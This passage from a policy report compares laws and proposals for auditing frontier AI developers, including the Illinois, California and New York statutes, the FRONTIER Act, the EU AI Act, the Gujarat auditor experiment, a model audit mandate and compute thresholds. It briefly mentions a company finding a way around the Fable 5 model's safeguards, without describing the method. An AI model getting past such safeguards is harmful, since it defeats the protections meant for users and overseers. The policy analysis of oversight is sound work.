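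The lead auditor signs the audit report, which must state whether the developer has substantially complied with the rules, describe any material departures from them and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also explain the audit's methods and the kind of information the auditor reviewed, which would help readers judge how far to trust the conclusion.

The audit covers only one section of the act, which deals with the developer's framework, release reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different section, so an auditor has no express duty to check whether the developer reported them on time. Developers also write their own frameworks, so one that promises only a weak test, such as the two hundred textbook questions in the earlier pathogen example, could pass the audit by running that test and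 describing it honestly.

The auditor has a right to all "materials" reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. The act does not expressly mention access to the model itself, and a developer might argue that its documents are enough. The developer may also make the auditor read the materials on its premises, and may restrict copying and note-taking. These rules reduce the risk of leaks, but they could make it harder for an auditor to keep the kind of work papers that the PCAOB inspects.

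The law firm Cooley warns clients that regulators could use audit reports to find gaps between a company's policies and its practices. It advises them to consider legal privilege, which lets a company withhold some communications with its lawyers. A developer that kept its most sensitive safety discussions under privilege could leave the auditor with fewer records to review.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the attorney general. If either asks for access to the report, it still receives a redacted version. The act protects any unredacted version the state holds from freedom-of-information requests. But it gives the state no clear right to obtain one, so the attorney general's office may see no more of the audit than the public does.

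The act requires developers to retain an auditor annually but sets no deadline for completing the audit. A developer that hires an auditor in early 2028 might not have a report to publish until late that year or afterwards.

### Who may call themselves an auditor

California is building a system for approving AI auditors, which Illinois lacks, but it doesn't require anyone to use them. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on September 9, 2026. SB 813 states that no developer has to hire an auditor as a condition of developing or operating AI in the state, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes the two bills as new audit requirements.

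California's SB 813 sets up a voluntary licensing scheme for private AI auditors that takes effect on January 1, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* (Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney). The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to decide how a firm can qualify as an "independent verification organization", the law's term for a licensed private auditor. The agency must consider technical expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the company being assessed. It must also develop procedures for suspending or removing auditors for reasons such as misleading audit reports or cybersecurity lapses. Approved auditors will report yearly to the agency and the legislature on their methods and funding.

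An earlier version of SB 813 would have created a state AI standards commission and directed the state to develop minimum safety standards. Amendments on August 24 removed both, according to BSA, a software industry group that welcomed the change but still thought the remaining framework premature. Developers have one modest reason to volunteer for an audit. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, a court may treat an audit that followed the recognised standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

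AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the legislature's summary, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the agency must open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. SB 813 defines such an audit as a check of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The PCAOB has similar power over registration, but it inspects firms on a regular cycle, while the agency would act on alleged violations.

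Illinois will require its first audits in 2028. California may have only just settled its criteria by then, and its registry does not have to exist until a year later, so the first Illinois auditors will probably not have approval from any state.

Virginia's HB 797, enacted in 2026, directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of AI auditors and recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027, according to the Transparency Coalition. The law places no duties on developers.

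In December 2026, California lawmakers proposed going much further with the Assure Act, which would place independent safety auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models (PYMNTS, *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs*, 2026). If passed, it would bring embedded evaluators into state law for the first time.

### Federal testing by agreement

CAISI, the federal testing center, works under voluntary agreements with developers and has no statutory power to make them sign. It signed the first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, and signed more in May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the agreements cover national security risks before release, mainly in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons.

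President Trump added a second channel on June 2, 2026, with an executive order on AI innovation and security. Federal agencies must develop a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Ropes & Gray (2026) report that the National Security Agency (NSA) administers the benchmarks. The Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) lists the Treasury, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology among the agencies with work due within 60 days.

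Under President Trump's executive order on AI, developers may ask the government whether a model meets the threshold. If it does, they may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners", according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. They can also work with the government to choose those partners. The order rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Built In's *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*.

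The order gives the government a capability threshold but imposes no duty on a developer whose model crosses it. The threshold covers only hacking, so a model with dangerous biological knowledge and ordinary coding skills would not cross it. Because the benchmarks are classified, outsiders would have little way to check a finding that a model is below the threshold.

The most recent federal step is a White House accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed in September 2026. It contained four commitments but no dates. The White House published deadlines on December 3 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By December 31, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, each should have minimum internal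 standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

If the companies keep to these dates, they will have auditors a year before Illinois requires them. But the accord is voluntary, and Stan notes that it sets no date for finishing an audit. The auditors are also due a month before the minimum standards that could serve as their criteria, so they may have to start from each company's existing safety framework, which would make results hard to compare.

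### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

Congress could replace much of the state system. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representative Subramanyam hoped to amend after the Hugging Face breach, grew out of a bipartisan discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which appeared in the same week as the June executive order. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the draft would create a federal framework for AI and temporarily override certain state AI laws. The draft has no legal force, and if the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

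The executive branch cannot repeal a state law by itself, but it can challenge one in court. Pillsbury reports that the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. That law is quite different from the frontier AI statutes, but the case shows that the administration is willing to litigate.

The three states have also prepared for federal rules that leave their laws standing. California and New York may each let developers follow a federal standard instead of the state's incident-reporting rules if the federal standard is at least as strict. In Illinois, a developer could satisfy the entire act by following designated federal rules, but only if those rules also require independent audits at least equivalent to the state's. A federal law that required incident reports but not audits would leave the Illinois audit requirement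 in place unless Congress expressly overrode it.

### Europe, Britain and South Korea

The European Union's AI Act gives a public body direct legal access to models, which no US law described here does. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025, and the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. Models already on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. In November 2025, the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that would delay separate rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software but would not move the August 2026 date for general-purpose models.

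Providers of the most capable models, which the act treats as posing "systemic risk", must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". They must also keep technical documentation, including the computing power used in training, and hand it over if the AI Office asks.

Article 91 of the act lets the Commission demand documents and other information. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents do not settle whether the provider is complying. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this work and request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code. The AI Office is not required to examine every developer each year, so these powers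 suit an investigation better than a regular audit.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives companies a voluntary way to show that they meet the act's binding duties. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that follow this chapter send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model, and normally use independent outside evaluators. The act requires companies to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the chapter sets deadlines for the first report. A company has two days after it learns of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harms. Companies that have not signed have the same duties under the act and must show another way that they meet them.

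The UK AI Security Institute has no statutory right of access to developers' models or information. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and tests models under voluntary arrangements with developers. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but for now a developer could stop cooperating with the institute without breaking British law.

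South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Developers of systems above a compute threshold must identify and reduce risks throughout a system's life, maintain a process for responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. If the ministry suspects a violation, it can demand material or send officials to a company's offices to examine its records. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, and has said it will investigate during that time only in exceptional cases, such as those involving deaths. There is therefore little experience of how these powers work in practice.

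### What no public body can yet demand

| Type | Measure | Status and date | Reports or other duties | Who may inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | California SB 53 | In force since January 1, 2026 | Incidents within 15 days; internal-use summaries every three months | No inspection power |
| Binding | New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries every three months | No audit; new office can add reporting duties |
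| Binding | Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Incidents within 72 hours; internal-use summaries every three months; yearly audit | Private auditor; the state receives a redacted report |
| Binding on the state agency, optional for developers | California SB 813 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; criteria due by January 1, 2028 | Approved auditors report yearly | Approved auditors, if a developer hires them |
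| Binding on auditors | California AB 1405 | Signed September 9, 2026; registration from January 1, 2029 | Auditors must register | State agency may investigate auditors |
| Study | Virginia HB 797 | Enacted 2026 | Commission recommends licensing rules | Nobody |
| Binding | EU AI Act | Model duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Serious incidents without undue delay; documents on request | AI Office or experts the Commission appoints |
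| Binding | South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force since January 22, 2026; grace period on fines | Risk-management results to the ministry | Ministry officials, if they suspect a violation |
| Voluntary | CAISI agreements | First signed 2024; more in May 2026 | Testing before release | CAISI, by agreement |
| Voluntary for developers | US executive order | Signed June 2, 2026 | Up to 30 days' early access | Federal agencies, by agreement |
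| Voluntary | White House accord | September 2026; deadlines December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Hire an external auditor; set internal standards | Auditor the company hires |
| Voluntary | EU Code of Practice | Published July 2025 | Model reports; incident deadlines of two to 15 days | Outside evaluators, in most cases |
| Voluntary | UK AI Security Institute | No statutory powers | Testing by arrangement | The institute, by agreement |
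| Bill | FRONTIER Act | Before the House; not law | None yet | Nobody yet |
| Draft | Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | None; would temporarily override some state laws | Nobody yet |
| Proposal | California Assure Act | December 2026; not law | None yet | Would place independent auditors inside developers |

No US agency can use these laws to make a developer hand over a model for testing, before or after release. State attorneys general can generally subpoena documents, but only to build a case after a suspected violation. Illinois will require a private audit, but its law doesn't give the state a clear right to read the full report.

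Unreleased models are the largest gap. The European AI Office can evaluate a model on the EU market, but the AI Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a developer could dispute a demand to examine a model it uses only internally. The three American states ask about internal use but receive the developer's own summary and have no routine way to check it against the developer's records.

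No public body described here can station an inspector permanently at a frontier developer, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at each nuclear power plant. None routinely checks a company's declared training compute against its logs, although the EU can ask for the figure. None could have required OpenAI to share its monitoring alert of June 27, 2026, while the test was still running. New York's 72-hour rule was not yet in force, and even if it had been, it would have applied only if OpenAI already knew enough to believe that a critical safety incident had occurred.

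## Writing the mandate and keeping the auditor independent

A legislature that wanted to close these gaps would first have to decide what its audit body is for. The body could inform, by publishing what it finds and leaving others to act. It could certify, by stating whether a developer meets set criteria. Or it could license, so that no developer may release a model without its approval. Others can ignore a body that only informs, as bank regulators did with the GAO's advice on early triggers. A licensing body can block the release of a dangerous model, but whoever controls it can also delay a company's releases for reasons unrelated to safety.

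The main federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), falls between certifying and licensing. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed private auditor to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, and the secretary of commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill in July, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows it was referred to two House committees.

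Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. To apply that test, an auditor would have to weigh future medical discoveries against a small chance of mass death. That is a political judgment, and an auditor has no special claim to make it. A better statute would require the auditor to assess how large the risk is and how well the safeguards work, and leave the weighing to an official accountable to voters or legislators.

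### Leaders, budget and place in government

The FRONTIER Act would assign most of its duties to one official, the under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write minimum standards for safety frameworks, license and discipline auditors, review incident reports and settle disputes over redactions. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that a single line in the bill's definitions creates the job. The line lets the commerce secretary appoint the under secretary and sets no term, qualifications or grounds for removal. Presidents normally nominate under secretaries and the Senate confirms them, so this one would have less independent standing than most. The secretary would have to consult the under secretary before issuing or lifting an emergency order, but could disregard the advice.

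Fixed terms did not stop the SEC from replacing most of the PCAOB's board, and US courts have narrowed Congress's power to limit removals. Congress could still make interference slower and more visible by creating a board with staggered terms, setting qualifications for its members and requiring the president to give written reasons before dismissing a member.

An audit body also needs to be independent of offices that promote the industry. Congress broke up the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The Commerce Department, which houses CAISI and would house the new under secretary, helps American companies sell their products abroad. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) sees the location as an advantage because the department already runs export controls on advanced chips. That expertise is useful,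 but an audit body could draw on it without reporting to the commerce secretary.

Legislators can weaken an audit body by underfunding it, even if they leave its mandate unchanged. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), while Sexton puts the center's budget at $15 million. In June the House science committee voted unanimously to write CAISI into law with $20 million a year. Obernolte, who also sponsored that bill, called the sum insufficient and offered an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew an amendment that would have lifted a cap on the number of technical experts the center could hire.

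Sexton also wants at least $100 million a year. If each employee cost $400,000 including overheads, $100 million would pay for 250 people and leave nothing for computing power. The committee's $20 million would pay for 50 people.

A compulsory levy on developers would reduce the body's dependence on yearly appropriations. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) recommends a mix of public money and industry fees. But there are so few frontier developers that one company might supply a third of the levy, so the statute should set the formula and leave none of it open to negotiation. The FRONTIER Act's fees would cover only the cost of registering developers.

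### Three ways to divide the work

The simplest arrangement is for a government office such as CAISI to audit developers itself. Sexton notes that responsibility would be clear and that public staff could use classified information more easily. The drawbacks are delay and political control. New models appear every few months, while agencies such as the US Food and Drug Administration can take years to decide.

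Sexton's example of political control is a June 12, 2026 export control directive that effectively suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 model worldwide. The directive followed a call from another company that had found a way around the model's safeguards. The officials who took the call had not taken part in earlier safety tests. The government later lifted the restrictions without explaining what had changed. Sexton argues that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had similar capabilities and faced no such order. A statute with published criteria would make unequal treatment easier to detect, but giving CAISI the power to block releases would also give the White House another way to exert political control.

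Alternatively, private auditors could do the work under public supervision, as the FRONTIER Act proposes. They could hire faster and would be harder for a president to direct. Fathom, which campaigns for this approach, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers" that can improve their methods without waiting for new legislation. Sexton warns that auditors who depend on developers' fees could become rubber stamps. According to the memo, the bill also never requires anyone to decide, before release, whether a model should reach the public.

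Stein and colleagues favour splitting audits between public bodies and private firms. They examined who does the auditing in nine high-risk fields, including aviation, medical software, company accounts and cybersecurity at nuclear plants. Public bodies did more of the auditing where failures could badly hurt outsiders, the risks were poorly understood, the information was sensitive and companies' claims were expensive to verify. Private firms did more where the risks were familiar and there were many products, as with radio devices.

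Frontier AI has features of both groups. Stein and colleagues therefore propose that public staff, or experts appointed by a public body, run the tests that bear on national security or require access to a model's inner workings. Private auditors would check governance, most security controls and standard benchmarks, and the public body would accredit these auditors and review their work.

The study describes what governments do, which may differ from what works. It assumes that a system performs well when the type of auditor suits the risk, but does not measure whether audits caught more problems. It also classifies aviation as a field with heavy public involvement, although Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the 737 MAX.

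Its staffing estimate is similarly rough. Stein and colleagues scaled the number of auditing staff at other US regulators to the size of the American generative AI industry, then $25 billion. Scaling from medical devices gave 100 to 200 people, from aviation 600 to 900, and from nuclear cybersecurity 1,250 to 2,000. They concluded that a US public body would need hundreds of staff, with up to a dozen to investigate a single threat. The industry has grown a great deal since, but there are still few leading developers, and their number probably affects an auditor's workload more than the industry's size does.

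Since 2024, the United States has moved towards a weak version of the split through the classified hacking benchmarks and the White House accord on external auditors. Both are voluntary, and no public body supervises those auditors. In September 2026, OpenAI backed the FRONTIER Act, which would require independent audits. This was the first time the company had supported a federal mandate of this kind, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

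Splitting audits between a public body and private auditors is the most promising arrangement, because no public body is likely to have enough staff to audit everything and private auditors will struggle to get classified information. Its success depends largely on who chooses and pays the private auditors, and the FRONTIER Act leaves both to the developer.

### What happened when polluters stopped choosing their auditors

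The best evidence on that choice comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, factories there with high pollution potential had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. The rules looked strict, since auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row and could lose their certificates for false reports.

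Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. They randomly put about half into a treatment group and left the rest under the old rules for 2009 and 2010. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
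- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, which covered the cost of proper measurements and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. These colleges never competed for the same audits.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

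The team also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system and found that auditors had been making numbers up. For airborne particles, the auditors reported 7% of plants over the legal limit, but 59% were over it in the back-checks. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, compared with 19% of the back-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. Many auditors had probably not taken all the samples, since plants under the old system paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, much less than it cost to collect and analyse them.

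Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal. Better auditors joining the scheme cannot explain the result, because firms that audited plants in both groups reported more honestly under the new rules. Some false reporting continued. Auditors in the treatment group placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% in back-checks.

About six months after the last audits, emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower on average in the treatment group than in the comparison group, mostly because of cleaner wastewater. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of that gap, and the estimate falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the highest readings. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, which were also the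 plants the regulator was most likely to close or cut off from electricity.

Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms as a package, so they cannot say how much each part contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but they had no randomized comparison for that part. They estimate that the system cost about $1,300 per plant and, much more tentatively, that it brought benefits of $7,300. They warn that the back-checkers might start to collude with the auditors over a longer period.

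### How much of this transfers to AI

Central payment is the easiest measure to carry over from factory audits to AI audits. Collecting a levy from a few rich AI companies is simpler than collecting one from hundreds of factories, and the fee can be high enough to pay for thorough work. A public body should also be suspicious of any AI audit that costs less than the tests it claims to include.

Random assignment is harder for frontier AI because there may be few qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Suppose that five firms can audit a frontier developer, but one helped to write the developer's tests and another employs several of its former staff. That leaves three, few enough for the developer to cultivate them all. Each new auditor would also need months to learn the company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an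 auditor has to learn a client's books, and three years might suit AI. Even with three candidates, random assignment would stop a developer from dismissing an auditor who had criticised it.

Rotating auditors would probably achieve little if developers still chose them. Gujarat's auditors already had to leave a plant after three years, but they falsified readings anyway because a reputation for leniency helped them win the next client. Fathom's competitive market could corrupt audits in the same way if developers choose their auditors, who would then compete to please them. It could improve audits if a public body chooses the auditors and checks their results, because they could then compete on accuracy.

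Back-checks work only when a second auditor can repeat the measurement. An engineer can measure emissions from the same chimney with the same instrument, and an AI auditor can regrade a sample of answers, rerun a test on a saved copy of the model or compare a compute figure with the logs. But no measurement can show whether two hundred questions were enough to rule out that a model could help someone misuse a pathogen. If auditors were paid for agreeing with the checker on that question, they might only learn to guess what the checker thinks. The public body could instead have its own staff plant a weakness in a test model and see which auditors find it.

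Because there are few frontier developers, public staff could repeat a random part of every audit. They would suit this work because they would not compete for private audits. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order an extra assessment to reproduce an auditor's findings, but the bill sets no minimum number of these checks. In Gujarat, by contrast, auditors knew in advance that one reading in five would be checked on a second visit.

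More honest audits led to less pollution because the regulator was known to punish the worst offenders. If an AI audit body's findings had no consequences, it should expect honest reports but little change in developers' behaviour.

### Staff, conflicts and the company's own auditors

Competitive pay would help the body recruit technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of the US Food and Drug Administration's auditing teams, according to Stein and colleagues. They also suggest keeping a pool of accredited outside experts already under contract for periods when several new models arrive together.

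People hired from developers bring current knowledge, but also old loyalties and, often, shares in their former employer. Auditors leaving to join developers can be a bigger problem. KPMG, for example, obtained the PCAOB's secret inspection lists with the help of people it had hired from the board. A ban on anyone who has worked for an AI company would exclude too many qualified people. A narrower rule could require auditors to sell their shares in AI developers, and bar them for two years from auditing a former employer or joining a company they had audited. The restriction on joining audited companies will deter some applicants, so the audit body may have to pay people during the waiting period.

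Audit firms need similar rules. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act restricts the other services an auditor may sell to the company it audits, which addresses the conflict Arthur Andersen had at Enron. According to Duflo and colleagues, three former SEC chairmen asked Congress to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left that out of the act. The FRONTIER Act would require licensed auditors to show independence from the AI industry and report their sources of income. It would leave the details to the under secretary, and the GAO would report each year on whether the auditors were independent in practice.

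The bill would also protect licensed auditors from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model they had assessed, except in cases of willful misconduct. Few firms might accept the work without some protection. But the threat of a lawsuit is one reason for auditors to be careful, so removing it makes back-checks and the power to revoke a licence more important. An auditor would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards. But catastrophes are rare, so a careless auditor could keep its licence for years before one exposed its poor work.

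Developers can also audit themselves through an internal audit function, a team that checks management's controls and reports directly to the company's board. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* describes an arrangement in which a senior employee leads the work and brings in outside specialists, so that the most sensitive material can stay with staff. According to the paper, findings about a model's behaviour go out of date fastest, while those about board oversight and the authority to stop a release last longest. Major releases come about every 110 days, so a team that tested models once a year could miss two or three of them.

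Internal auditors depend on the company they audit for pay and promotion, as Boeing's safety reviewers did, so a public body should read their reports and recheck a sample of them.

### The dispute over having a regulator at all

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls for a regulator like the FAA, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release. He concedes that regulators often know too little to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects can be hard to predict until it is too late to manage them easily. For those reasons, Anthropic had previously supported laws that required little more than disclosure. Amodei thinks the evidence changed when the company's Claude Mythos Preview model showed that frontier AI poses real cybersecurity risks.

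Amodei's evidence is strongest for hacking. The essay says only that biological risks may follow soon, and that dangers from autonomous AI may come not long after. AI's lack of agreed standards also weakens the comparison with aviation, because a licensing regulator created now would have to invent the standards while enforcing them.

Amodei set out more detailed legislation in November, including outside testing, evaluators inside developers and government power to block risky training. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a regulator ends up serving the companies it oversees. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

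Sacks's charge is plausible as a warning. Large developers can afford lawyers and auditors that a new competitor cannot, and they employ many of the experts a regulator would consult when writing its tests. Anthropic and OpenAI may support audits because they think them necessary, because audits would burden rivals, or both. The terms they will accept matter more than their motives, because a company that wanted a friendly regulator would have reason to resist random assignment of auditors, central payment of their fees and public back-checks. These rules would make capture harder, and exempting small developers would reduce the burden on newcomers. Leaving developers unregulated would not free the government from their influence either. In the Fable 5 episode, one company's call led to restrictions on another's product.

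Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, question the priorities of this debate. They expect AI to be transformative, but argue that its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on its capabilities. They call for institutional reform and describe societal resilience, the ability to withstand harm, as the most neglected defence. If hospitals and power companies repair software flaws within days, for example, a model that can find those flaws is less dangerous, even if its developer is outside the auditor's reach.

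That is a good reason not to spend the whole safety budget on a gatekeeper, but a weaker argument against auditing, because hospitals and power companies can prepare better if an independent body tells them what the newest models can do. It is a reason to prefer a body that informs and certifies over one that only grants or refuses licences.

### A model mandate

The clauses below would create a body that informs and certifies. Public staff would run the most dangerous tests, and private auditors would run the rest. The numbers are starting points, since no evidence shows, for example, that three years is better than four.

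| Clause | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| **Purpose.** The body reports on risks and safeguards and certifies whether developers meet published criteria. Accountable officials decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. | Auditors making political judgments, as the FRONTIER Act's test would require |
| **Location.** The body belongs to no department that promotes AI companies or their exports. | The Atomic Energy Commission's conflicting duties |
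| **Leadership.** Five members serve staggered six-year terms after Senate confirmation. The president must send Congress written reasons 30 days before removing one. | The SEC's replacement of most of the PCAOB's board |
| **Money.** A compulsory levy, on a formula fixed by law, pays for the body and all required audits. Developers may not pay their auditors. | Fabricated pollution readings in Gujarat |
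| **Assignment.** The body chooses each auditor at random from qualified firms without a conflict, for three years. | Companies shopping for a lenient auditor |
| **Back-checks.** Public staff repeat a random part of every audit and can suspend an auditor who fails. | BF Borgers, which kept auditing after failing inspections |
| **Public testing.** Public staff with security clearance run classified tests and review new dangerous capabilities. They may not delegate this work to the developer. | The FAA's poor understanding of MCAS on the 737 MAX |
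| **Staff.** The body sets competitive pay, with no cap on technical hires. Auditors sell their shares in developers and observe two-year waiting periods. | Too few FAA staff to supervise Boeing; KPMG's use of former PCAOB employees |
| **Internal audit.** Each developer's head of internal audit reports to the board and may contact the public body directly, with protection from dismissal. | Boeing employees' knowledge of a failed simulator test that apparently never reached the FAA |
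| **Overruling.** An official who rejects the body's technical finding must give written reasons, which the body publishes unless security prevents it. | The unexplained reversal on Fable 5; FAA managers overruling their own experts |
| **Outside review.** The GAO reports every year on the body's work and the independence of its auditors. | The unexplained fall in faults that the PCAOB recorded at the largest audit firms |

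## Deciding which developers and models are covered

The model mandate still needs a definition of the developers it covers. Legislators can choose among five tests: the compute used to train a model, the company's revenue, its spending on AI research, the number of people who use its products, and case-by-case designation by an agency.

### The tests in law and in Congress

The EU, the three American states and the FRONTIER Act all start with training compute. The states then use revenue to decide which developers have the heavier duties. New York's original bill applied only to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The final version dropped the cost test and adopted California's revenue figure, as Morrison Foerster's *New York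 Amends the RAISE Act* explains. Illinois enacted the same compute and revenue tests, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| Law or bill | Model test | Company test for heavier duties | Who can change the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (in force) | More than 10^25 operations creates a presumption of systemic risk; the Commission can designate other models | None | European Commission |
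| California SB 53 (in force) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature, with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by January 1, 2027 |
| New York RAISE Act (takes effect January 1, 2027) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature; the Department of Financial Services can write rules under the act |
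| Illinois SB 315 (takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028) | More than 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year | Legislature, with yearly reports that may recommend changes, the first due by January 1, 2029 |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | More than 10^26 operations | Large: revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over 36 months. Very large: revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in spending over 36 months | Under secretary of commerce, who may only raise them |

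Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to tax authorities, but a revenue threshold can take effect months after a developer crosses it. In California, a developer whose revenue for the year passed $500 million in September 2027 would not count as large until January 2028, and could release a major model in between.

A revenue test also misses a well-funded company that sells nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post about the FRONTIER Act, notes that an earlier draft let such a company train frontier models with no duties. The bill now requires every developer that passes 10^26 operations to report safety incidents, whatever its revenue. Both of the bill's higher tiers still require revenue as well as spending, so a laboratory that spent $12 billion over three years and sold nothing would owe no safety framework or audit, although the post considers the problem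 fixed.

Research spending is a better guide to what a company is attempting. The FRONTIER Act counts this spending whether or not the company's accounts treat it as an expense. Representative Scott Franklin says in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, published by Rep. Obernolte's office, that a spending test spares smaller innovators from red tape. The bill also counts spending on security and evaluation, which is a flaw because a company that tests its models more thoroughly moves closer to the threshold. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) lists avoiding such penalties for risk reduction among its aims. The effect would be small for a company spending $1 billion, and legislators could remove it by excluding security and evaluation costs.

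The number of users indicates how many people a faulty product could reach. Under Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, the Commission considers user numbers when it decides whether to designate a model. A model with at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU is presumed to have a high market impact. But a model has no customers before release, and the research model behind most of the Hugging Face breach never had any.

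An agency with the power to designate models can consider any evidence, so it can cover a model that falls below every numerical threshold. But it has to know about the model first, and developers cannot be sure in advance whether the rules will apply to them. Officials could also use the power against a company they dislike, which is a real concern after the Fable 5 episode.

### Why legislators chose compute

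President Biden's Executive Order 14110 brought the 10^26 figure into US policy in October 2023 by requiring developers to notify the government about models above it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the states kept the figure. Anderljung and colleagues, and Egan and Heim, suggested compute thresholds in 2023. Heim and Koessler (2024) made a detailed case for them in *Training Compute Thresholds* and concluded that compute was then the most suitable test for deciding which models deserved scrutiny.

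One argument for compute thresholds is that a developer knows its compute before it knows its evaluation results or user numbers. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small companies, and cloud providers can help confirm how much a customer used.

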